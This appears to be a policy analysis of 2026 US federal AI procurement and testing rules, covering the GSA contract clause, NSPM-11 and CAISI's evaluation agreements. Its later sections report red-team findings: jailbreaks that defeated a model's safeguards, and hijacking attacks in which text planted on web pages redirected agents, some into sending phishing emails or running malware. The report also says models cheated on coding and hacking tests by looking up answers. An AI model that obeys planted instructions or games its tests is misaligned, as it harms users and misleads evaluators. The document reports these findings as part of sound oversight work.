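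GSA narrowed the ban on refusals by adding that it did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A refusal trained into the model could therefore apparently have stayed. But a usage policy against surveillance would have lost its force, and the supplier would have had to remove any filter that enforced it. An agency and a supplier could also agree to revise the license for a particular order, so a supplier whose product the agency badly wanted might have won back some of its limits.

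Other paragraphs dealt with safety more directly. The government could run its own automated tests at any time, for bias, truthfulness, safety or anything else it chose. The supplier had to provide the tools for this, but the government did not have to reveal its methods. Before replacing a model, the supplier had to make a reasonable effort to give the agency 30 days of early access to a major new version, or 15 days to a minor one.

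If a change materially increased bias or weakened the model's safeguards, the supplier also had to report it within seven days of identifying it. The supplier had to explain the purpose of the change, how it had evaluated the change and what new limitations it had found. An agency could therefore use a weakened model for a week or more before hearing about the change, but it would then get information that few customers receive.

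These terms would help an agency carry out its testing duties under M-25-21. However, they gave the agency the right to test a model without requiring it to, and they set no minimum score. The supplier had to hand over "existing commercial documentation", including known limitations and whatever the agency needed for its impact assessment. That paragraph did not require the developer to measure anything new, such as how often its model misread medical records.

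The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was also narrower than it sounds, because GSA took its definition of an incident from a 2014 information security law about threats such as break-ins and stolen data. If a chatbot wrongly told a thousand veterans that they had lost their benefits, the deadline probably wouldn't apply, because nobody had compromised the system. For problems like this, the draft required only a channel for officials to report "operational concerns".

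### What changed in June

Industry criticized the March draft for its broad scope, its ban on foreign components and the unlimited license, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA put off adopting the draft and published a heavily revised version on June 17.

The government's license narrowed the most. Crowell & Moring explains that the government could now use a model only for the purposes defined in the contract or order, and only with the features the supplier sold commercially. An agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions about tax forms, for example, could no longer assume it could also use the chatbot to profile taxpayers.

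Crowell & Moring's comparison does not show whether the ban on refusals survived. A supplier could have argued that its usual refusals were part of the commercial product the agency had agreed to buy. But GSA kept a paragraph giving the clause priority over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms, so a supplier that relied only on its usage policy would have had a weaker case.

GSA kept most of the safety terms in its June wording, which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes at length. The coalition, whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, objected to the 72-hour incident deadline and the seven-day notice, which both remained. The March notice seemed to cover only safeguards "impacting lawful usage", and GSA slightly broadened it by removing those words. The government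 also kept its right to test, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026).

The June draft was stricter about accuracy than the March one. The March draft required a supplier to make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles. Under the June draft, the supplier had to "ensure" that the model was developed in line with them, and the model "must be truthful" when asked for facts. The coalition replied, correctly, that no language model can guarantee this, since all of them sometimes invent things. The June wording would therefore have put every supplier in breach from the first day, and agencies would have had to decide which breaches to act on.

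GSA also replaced its catch-all term "service provider" with four roles. In the arrangement that brought Claude to the Pentagon, Anthropic would have been the "LLM developer" (LLM stands for large language model), AWS would have been the "system operator" because it hosted the model, and Palantir would have been the "system integrator". The fourth role, still called "service provider", is for a company that delivers the finished product to government users. One company could hold several roles.

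Each role came with its own flow-down clause, a set of terms that the prime contractor must pass on to its suppliers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms would apply to companies that were not parties to the main contract. This was the closest GSA came to dividing responsibility by what each company does.

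### The clause now in force

GSA settled the text in late September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that applies across a whole category of contracts. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts. It took effect on October 19, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends parts of the clause to private buyers. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. Until then, the clause is agency policy, which GSA can withdraw.

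| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data, except in common products or for incidental uses | Purchases of chatbots, agents and similar products that handle government data, including office software in which AI is a material feature |
| Government's own tests | Allowed at any time | Allowed at any time | Allowed |
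| Notice of weakened safeguards | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | The model "must be truthful" | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Prime contractor answers for its service providers | Four roles, each with a flow-down clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
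| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap left for the contracting officer to fill in | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The government's power to suspend a model has grown. Under the drafts, a suspension lasted until the supplier fixed the performance problem, which implied that a problem had to exist. An agency can now stop using a model without showing that anything is wrong with it. This power is useful when officials suspect a fault they can't yet prove, but an administration could also use it against a supplier it disliked.

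Zava values advance notice of a model change together with access to the next model and the buyer's own tests, because notice is of little use to a customer who can't try the replacement. Agencies have more reason than most buyers to want to try a new version first, since it could invalidate the results of testing they did under M-25-21, but they will still need staff who know what to test for.

### Obligations that follow the data

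GSA removed the definitions of the four roles from the final clause, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A prime contractor must now pass the terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, but a company counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had asked for a similar limit over the summer, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (quoted by Will).

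That rule makes sense for protecting privacy, since a company that never handles an agency's records can't leak them, but it works poorly for safety. Suppose a developer gives a model to a cloud company that runs it for an agency, and never sees a prompt itself. The developer may fall outside the flow-down terms, although it is the only company that can retrain the model and probably the first to learn of a fault. The June draft would have covered the developer because it built the model.

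The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but the coalition wrote that a contractor often hears of a change to a model only if the developer publishes release notes. The seven-day reporting period starts when somebody identifies the change, so a contractor that never hears of it may never have to report it. According to the coalition, contractors also have little power to demand more information, because the large developers won't negotiate their standard terms.

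The coalition wanted GSA to excuse contractors from failures they can't control. On its own, that would leave neither company responsible to the government for those failures, because the developer would have promised it nothing. The coalition also offered a better alternative: GSA could negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of approved companies for contractors to choose from. GSA has far more bargaining power than a small software firm, and the developers would then owe their duties to the government.

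GSA's June draft required contractors to use "due diligence" in choosing suppliers. The revised clause requires "best efforts" to carry out due diligence. Contractors must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours. The June draft required them to report "any known non-adherence", which the coalition said would overwhelm officials with notices about trivial paperwork.

Open models posed a separate problem because anyone can download them, so there may be no contract with their developers through which to pass on terms. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called these flow-down duties unworkable (PSC (2026)). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia worried the June draft might exclude open-source AI altogether. GSA responded with an exception to its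 rules on foreign control for models whose code, training data and weights are all public, but not for those that publish only their weights. The distinction makes some sense, since outsiders can inspect a model much more thoroughly when its code and training data are public.

The privacy rules can also make faults harder to find and fix. In June GSA wanted suppliers to process government data without people reading it. The coalition asked whether this ruled out human review to check a model's safety or look for abuse. It also objected that suppliers could not use feedback containing government data to improve their systems, even if the feedback revealed a defect. A supplier could presumably reproduce the defect with invented data and then fix it, but this may be difficult for rare faults. The final clause gives companies that provide hosting, support, security and maintenance more access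 to the data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

### What a supplier has to pay

Under GSA's March draft, if an agency ended a contract because the supplier had failed to comply with the unbiased AI principles, the supplier would be liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs", the expense of removing its system. This was the only cost the clause specified for a breach. For a weakened safeguard, a late incident report or a failed safety test, the agency could suspend the model or use ordinary contract remedies, such as ending the contract.

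A safety failure could sometimes have led to the charge indirectly, because truthfulness was one of the two principles. An agency might have ended a contract over a model that kept inventing medical advice. But a model that gave out instructions for making a weapon could still have met both principles, truthfulness and neutrality.

Trump's July 2025 order explains why GSA's draft charges suppliers for noncompliance but not for safety failures. The order told agencies to make suppliers pay decommissioning costs if they failed to comply and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time. GSA copied the charge into its draft but left out the time to fix the problem. No equivalent order told GSA to charge suppliers for safety failures.

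The June draft kept the link to the principles but was fairer to suppliers. Suppliers would owe the money only if they failed to fix the problem after written notice, and the government would have to explain the basis for its finding. The coalition still objected that the wrong company could be charged. A model's neutrality depends mostly on its training, so an integrator that had configured everything correctly might have to pay for a developer's choices. The coalition asked GSA to charge contractors only for problems they had caused.

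In the final clause, GSA capped these costs at 25% of the affected order, so a supplier with a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000. According to Will, the cap applies after a termination for cause, where the supplier is at fault, but Will doesn't specify which faults count. GSA must have reworded the condition that triggers the charge, because the earlier wording referred to a list of principles that is no longer in the clause. If any termination for cause now qualifies, a supplier that hid a weakened safeguard could also face the charge. If GSA instead tied the charge to the new duty on accuracy, most safety failures still wouldn't trigger it.

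Either way, the money covers the agency's cost of getting rid of the system, and none of it would go to a person whose benefits stopped because of the model's mistake.

### Accuracy and ideology

Civil liberties groups worried more about what the government might punish than about who pays. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, signed a joint letter with EPIC, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology that named the unbiased AI principles as a main concern. An official who can end a contract because a model is not "neutral" can pressure the developer to change what the model says about politics.

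GSA made substantial concessions to them by removing most references to the principles. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from procurement law professor Jessica Tillipman's reaction to the removal. Tillipman said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and in a contract. Suppliers must instead make reasonable efforts to build a model that prioritizes "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Engineers can measure at least part of that, for example by checking how often a model confidently answers questions that have no answer.

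Some of the original language remains, so agencies can still ask suppliers for documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles, and can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she didn't know what that phrase meant and feared it could become a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the accuracy requirement to pressure a supplier, though with less leeway than before.

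GSA put bias, truthfulness, safety and ideological content in the same sentence and let agencies keep their test methods secret. A supplier told that its model has failed may not be able to work out whether the agency found a dangerous error or disliked an answer, which would make the tests less useful. Publishing the general method and withholding only the test questions would make the reason for a failure clear without helping anyone cheat.

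Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said several parts could still keep technology companies out of government work. Losing those companies would be a real drawback if it left agencies with fewer models to choose from, although the final clause requires little that a careful developer wouldn't already have on file.

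## The testing duties in the 2024 national security memorandum and what replaced them

OMB's rules on testing AI do not cover national security systems. President Biden set separate rules for those systems on October 24, 2024, in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with NSPM-11.

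Biden split testing into two jobs. A few government offices would do public-risk testing, which checks whether a new model could endanger people at large, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each agency would do its own suitability testing, which checks whether the model is fit for the agency's secret work. A model can pass one and fail the other, for example if it refuses every question about nerve gas but confuses two men with similar names.

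### Testing for dangers to the public

In section 3.3(c), Biden made the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office now called CAISI, the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after release. The institute was to lead the unclassified tests, which covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and how far a model can act on its own. It could also examine risks to privacy and free expression.

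Section 3.3(e) gave the institute 180 days to pursue pre-release tests of at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation", so a developer could refuse. The institute also had to write guidance for developers and report to the president every year on its test results, whether any fixes had worked and whether the testing methods were adequate.

Section 3.3(f) gave the classified work to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The NSA had 120 days to develop fast tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department had the same time to seek to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks. It was to complete an initial evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it. Where appropriate, it would also test versions with extra training, which might be more dangerous than the version on sale.

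Every agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to send the results to the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute, a single civilian office, could then have seen much of what the government knew about a model's dangers.

### Why the institute did not test for the agencies

Under section 3.3(d), the responsibilities for deciding whether a model was good enough for the government's own national security work "lie with agencies considering such use", and the institute had no part in them. For example, if the NSA wanted Claude to sort intercepted messages, it had to find out for itself whether Claude could do it. Agencies could also test a model before its public release to help them decide whether to buy it.

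This division makes sense because a Commerce Department office doesn't normally have the intercepted messages, and its staff may not know which mistakes an analyst would catch. The two testers can also interpret the same result in opposite ways. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, the institute would report a danger, while an NSA team that breaks into foreign networks would see a useful tool.

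But the division left each agency to judge whether the model it wanted worked. The division was also less clear than it looks, because the institute was supposed to test whether models would "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", which an agency would very much want to know before letting a model operate tools on a classified network.

Biden's memorandum allowed the institute to pass its findings to other agencies "as appropriate", and it required the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to work out how to share information when a contractor's system proved risky. But it did not make an agency's approval of a model depend on the institute's results. An official who installed a model because the institute had tested it would have been relying on tests done for another purpose.

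### What an agency had to do before using a model

Section 4.2(e) of the memorandum called for a more detailed rulebook, and the White House published it the same day, under the title *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the memorandum as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. An agency that couldn't see a model's training data had to get a description of it from the supplier, but the agency was still responsible for assessing the data.

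The framework banned some uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to work out someone's religion from biometric data alone. They could not circulate intelligence analysis based only on AI output without a sufficient warning to the reader. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

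The framework called a second group of uses "high-impact", a term that meant much the same as in OMB's later civilian rules but also covered risks to national security. The list included labeling someone a suspected terrorist when the label could affect that person's liberty. The framework deferred to Directive 3000.09 on AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Agencies had 180 days to adopt twelve minimum practices for high-impact uses. One was to test the system in realistic conditions and confirm that it worked as intended and that its risks were under control, "or else the agency should not use the AI system". Another was a separate evaluation, where practicable, by a reviewer who had not been directly involved in developing the system. That reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer, so the evaluation did not have to be independent of the agency.

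The tool described earlier, which summarized field reports and blamed the wrong man for an attack, would very likely have counted as high-impact, because an officer could arrest someone based on its summary. The agency would have had to test it on realistic reports, record the ways it might fail and teach its officers about them. If nobody had checked whether the tool confused names, an investigator could have identified the agency, and perhaps the official, who skipped the test.

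A chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would seriously impede critical operations. The officer had to give written reasons and tell the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Waivers did not cover the banned uses. The framework also exempted trials run only to help an agency decide what to buy, as long as the agency wasn't already using the product in its operations.

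### How much the agencies completed

Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum, before any of the main testing deadlines. The institute had already come close to its target of testing two models. It and its British counterpart published results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. The Claude model had gone on sale two days before Biden signed, so only the o1 test could have been a response to the memorandum. In January 2025 the institute published a second draft of its guidance for developers on preventing misuse.

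Much less is known about the classified work. Biden did not order the NSA or the Energy Department to publish what they found, and the yearly reports were for the president. It is also unclear how many agencies were following the twelve practices by the April 2025 deadline. The framework required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to publish a yearly count of their waivers, which would give some indication of compliance. But a count of zero from a department with many high-impact systems would be ambiguous, since it could mean that the department was following the practices carefully or that it was not applying the rules.

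### What NSPM-11 requires instead

Section 2(c) of Trump's NSPM-11 requires that all AI adopted by the national security agencies be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also calls for rigorous testing and bars suppliers from having the ability to disable a system.

The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that also keeps working under other conditions. It defines controllability as people's ability to monitor and correct a system, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues "a given set of objectives".

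Steerability comes closest to alignment, but an agency could show that a model is steerable without learning much about its alignment. A model might follow its instructions throughout a test and behave differently when working alone. The definition doesn't require evaluators to look for that, though the testing methods Trump ordered might.

| | 2024 memorandum and framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
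| Public-risk testing | The institute leads unclassified tests, the NSA tests for cyber risks and the Energy Department for nuclear ones | Names no lead tester; security partnerships with willing companies may include joint exercises that look for weaknesses |
| Suitability testing | The agency that wants to use the model | The national security agencies collectively |
| Systems that need testing | High-impact uses and uses that affect federal staff | All AI that these agencies adopt |
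| What a test must show | The system works as intended in realistic conditions, with its risks under control | The system is secure and functions properly; no minimum score |
| After a failed test | The agency should not use the system | No stated consequence |
| Separate reviewer | Required where practicable | No requirement |
| Sharing of safety results | With the institute, within 30 days | No requirement |
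| Testing methods | Benchmarks and guidance from the institute, and each agency's own tests | Standard methods from the Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence |

Trump's memorandum is broader in one respect, because it calls for testing every system. Most of the 2024 practices would not have applied to a tool that drafts supply orders, but section 2(c) covers it. Standard methods could also be an improvement, since agencies that test the same model in different ways may not be able to compare results. For the riskiest uses, though, Biden's framework was far more specific about what an agency had to do and when it had to stop.

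Nguyen is partly right that Biden sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body and that Trump "brings testing in-house". Trump ended the institute's formal role in public-risk testing under the memorandum, and NSPM-11 mentions neither the institute nor the Commerce Department. But suitability testing was already in-house under section 3.3(d) of Biden's memorandum. The Pentagon did what that memorandum expected of a customer when it tested each new version of Claude before approving it.

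Nguyen also says the security agencies are building independent evaluation, but nothing in NSPM-11 requires an evaluator to be independent of the agency that wants the model. The 2024 framework at least called for an evaluator from outside the project.

The repeal also ended the rule that kept the institute out of suitability testing. An agency could now ask CAISI to help judge whether a model is suitable for secret work without contradicting a presidential memorandum, although it is not required to. CAISI's voluntary tests for public risks continue because they do not depend on NSM-25.

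The NSA now has a larger part in both kinds of testing. It is helping to write the standard methods, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that it has a key role in the government's new voluntary program for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The NSA has the experts for this work and had already been testing for cyber risks. But as an intelligence agency, it has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws, so it has less reason than a standards office to want that ability reduced.

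### The documents due in September and October

Trump left most of the detail to later documents. Three of them bear directly on testing.

| Section | Due | Who writes it | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(c) | September 3, 2026 | OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems | A policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements |
| 5(e) | October 3, 2026 | The director of national intelligence, the Pentagon and the NSA | A strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices |
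| 5(f) | October 3, 2026 | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence | Standard methods for testing AI |

No public version of the testing methods, the strategy or the governance policy had come to light by early December 2026, so outsiders can't yet say what they require. The agencies may still have met their deadlines. They only had to submit a draft of the testing methods to two White House officials by October 3, with publication to follow "where appropriate", and the strategy also goes to the White House for review first. Only the governance policy had to be issued by its deadline. Trump ordered a classified annex to the memorandum for the same day, and it may contain some of the rules.

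The governance policy matters most for responsibility. Trump told the officials writing it to match the civilian rules in M-25-21 as closely as possible, "to the extent appropriate". A close match would bring back much of what the 2024 framework required, because OMB's minimum practices for civilian agencies are similar. But the officials could decide that very little of this is appropriate for secret work. Some civilian rules do fit badly; for example, a person can't appeal if he doesn't know that an intelligence agency has flagged him.

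The committee works mainly on computer security, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out its structure along with cybersecurity rules for the same systems. That experience will help with stolen models and corrupted training data, but it is less useful when a model nobody has tampered with misreads a report. OMB's part in writing the policy may correct for this, since OMB's civilian rules also cover ordinary errors.

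In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents. One of those agencies appears to be CAISI under a new "super intelligence" name, so the two offices still work together. But the advice deals with incidents and does not appear to be any of the three documents. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to cover technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but the public text never uses the term again and doesn't tell agencies what to do after a model fails.

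Weapons are handled separately, as they were in 2024. The Pentagon must review Directive 3000.09 every year after the revision due in September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. The definitions also affect testing because they determine which systems the directive covers.

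### Whether the old memorandum slowed adoption

The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". Horowitz treats the similar charge that Biden's memorandum "burdened American AI adoption" as typical White House rhetoric.

The charge has some basis. Each agency needed a chief AI officer, a governance board and a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, on top of the twelve practices. An agency that repeated the realistic test for every new version of a model would have struggled to meet Hegseth's goal of getting new models to users within 30 days. The burden would have been greatest for a small intelligence office with few engineers.

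Most everyday uses of AI were never classed as high-impact, and an agency could get a waiver from a practice that threatened critical operations. The institute's tests were voluntary for developers, and it could not use them to block a purchase. Biden had also ordered agencies to buy and approve AI faster. Trump's complaint that earlier policy made the government dependent on single suppliers does not fit NSM-25 well, since the memorandum's stated aims included access to "a wide range of AI systems".

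The timing also counts against the charge that NSM-25 slowed adoption. It was still formally in force when the Pentagon signed its 2025 agreements, opened GenAI.mil and announced eight suppliers for its classified networks. The rules may have done little to slow officials down, or officials may have ignored them. Either way, they do not seem to have been a large obstacle, although adoption might have been faster without them. NSPM-11 cites no system that the old rules delayed. Some delay was intended for high-impact uses. The value of the rules there depends on whether the tests caught enough errors to justify the wait, and there are no public figures on that.

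### Whether the new memorandum removed protections

EPIC says NSPM-11 removed guardrails, and the text largely supports this. Small Wars Journal notes that Trump dropped the "multi-layered pre-deployment review requirements". He also dropped the list of banned uses.

The loss of the shared list of bans matters more for some bans than for others. Some repeated existing law. Agencies still may not unlawfully suppress speech or discriminate, and NSPM-11 still forbids censorship and unlawful surveillance. Others went further than a general duty to obey the law, including the ban on reading people's emotions without a good reason, the conditions on casualty estimates, and the warning label on intelligence that came only from AI. Departments may have kept some of these limits in their own policies. A new policy modeled on M-25-21 might not restore the shared list, because that OMB memo relies mainly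 on precautions for risky uses rather than bans.

The old framework gave nobody a right to sue, and the officials who applied it worked for the agencies it covered. If the Pentagon was ignoring the twelve practices, their repeal changed little about how it operated. But the repeal removed a written standard that an inspector or a member of Congress could have held the Pentagon to.

Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" immediately, rather than keeping them in force while OMB and the committee took up to 90 days to write a replacement. An agency that installed the field-report tool in July 2026 would still have had to follow its own department's rules and the general duty to test in section 2(c). But no public government-wide rule for national security systems would have required it to run that test on realistic reports, or to keep the tool out of use if it failed.

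## What the voluntary testing agreements with CAISI cover

CAISI gets access to frontier models through agreements with the developers. Five companies have signed one since 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Government scientists can examine these companies' models before they are released to the public. An agency that later buys one of the models may wrongly assume that the government has already checked most of what it needs to know.

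### From two agreements to five

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the terms. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The two sides would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

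The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the earlier partnerships now follow the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said the Anthropic and OpenAI deals are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Anthropic therefore had a working agreement with one department two months after another designated it a supply chain risk.

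The full text of the agreements does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell exactly what changed, but the announcements differ in emphasis. The 2024 announcement was about safety "across a range of risk areas", while the 2026 one is about national security and competition with other countries and does not contain the word "safety".

Six days after the May announcement, Reuters found that the Commerce Department had removed it from its website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The deletion hid little information, because NIST has the announcement on its website and sent it out in an email bulletin. The agreements themselves are unpublished, which leaves a much bigger gap in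 the record.

### What the testers get

Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a network may still be capable of explaining it. Someone who steals the model or finds a way around its refusals could get that explanation, so evaluators try to measure what the model can do without its refusals. These results may be more relevant to a government buyer than tests of the public version, because models such as Claude Gov have fewer safeguards than the ones on general sale.

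The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can ask questions that are themselves secret, such as questions about weapons design. This doesn't mean they test the systems that intelligence agencies run in those environments. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the testing, and a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce gives CAISI regular feedback.

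By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, including some on unreleased models. The results go to the developers, who may improve their products, and to officials who want to know what the models can do. CAISI has published reports on far fewer models than it has evaluated.

CAISI needed no agreement for some of the reports it did publish, because anyone can download the models they covered. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd cites two such evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The public therefore has recent, detailed results for models that few US agencies are likely to use, and much less information about the models that agencies have installed.

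CAISI may have stopped even this publishing. On June 26, Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, describes a pause while the administration put a new executive order into effect. The administration reportedly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold attack methods, but a weak reason to withhold the fact that a model failed a test. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

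CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall became director in the spring of 2026 after Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and the influence of outside interests have undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. Companies hand over their most valuable unreleased products partly because they trust the recipients, so frequent changes of leadership could seriously damage that trust.

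### Capabilities, safeguards and alignment

A test of dangerous capabilities measures what a model could help someone do. In December 2024, the American and British institutes published their joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. The American team tested o1 on 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. The three challenges that only o1 solved all involved cryptography.

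The score did not show whether o1 would refuse a criminal's request, and it was very weak evidence of how well o1 would summarize a field report. The challenges were also public, so o1 may have seen the solutions during training.

A test of safeguards measures how easily someone can get around a model's protections. A month earlier, the same two institutes had reported on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals. In most cases, Claude gave answers that its built-in safeguards should have blocked.

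CAISI did more elaborate work in 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a web browser and other tools for its user. According to an OpenAI blog post that September, CAISI's staff found two security flaws that looked harmless on their own because other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. The staff combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which text planted on a web page gives the agent new instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

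NIST also credits CAISI's joint work with the British institute for security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the best public evidence that the agreements make models safer, because outsiders found real flaws that the developers had good reason to fix quickly.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered both capabilities and safeguards. It compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones on 19 benchmarks. It also tested whether planted instructions could divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions. In a simulation, some of them sent phishing emails or ran malware. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

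The 8% doesn't show how much American safeguards improved after Claude's far worse result in 2024, because the models, prompts and jailbreaks were different. It would also be of little help to an agency choosing between two American models.

None of these evaluations tested alignment directly. In the hijacking tests an attacker caused the failure, whereas a misaligned model goes wrong without one. To test for misalignment, an evaluator might give an agent a long task, powerful tools and a forbidden shortcut, and watch whether it takes the shortcut when nobody seems to be watching. In late 2025, CAISI staff described models that had cheated on coding and hacking tests, for example by looking up the answers online. They treated the cheating mostly as a threat to the accuracy of the scores, although it is also evidence about alignment.

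No published CAISI evaluation appears to have tested a model as a government agency had deployed it. The test of ChatGPT Agent came closest because testers attacked the whole product, including its tools, but they used the version that OpenAI sold to the public. Whatever an integrator adds for a government customer could introduce new vulnerabilities or remove existing ones. The tool whose output blamed the wrong man for an attack could have been running on a model that did well in every CAISI test.

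### The June 2026 order

President Trump set up a second testing program on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Trump gave the program to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, rather than to CAISI. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.

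The three agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at advanced hacking and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models are over it after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

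The 30-day period precedes release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The draft had also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the signed version as even lighter than the draft, which was already voluntary.

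| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | CAISI, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| What they test | Capabilities and risks that bear on national security, and the security of the models themselves | Advanced hacking ability |
| When they get the model | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
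| What follows from a result | Feedback to the developer | The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered |
| Who sees the results | The developer and officials; the public in some cases | Classified; shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

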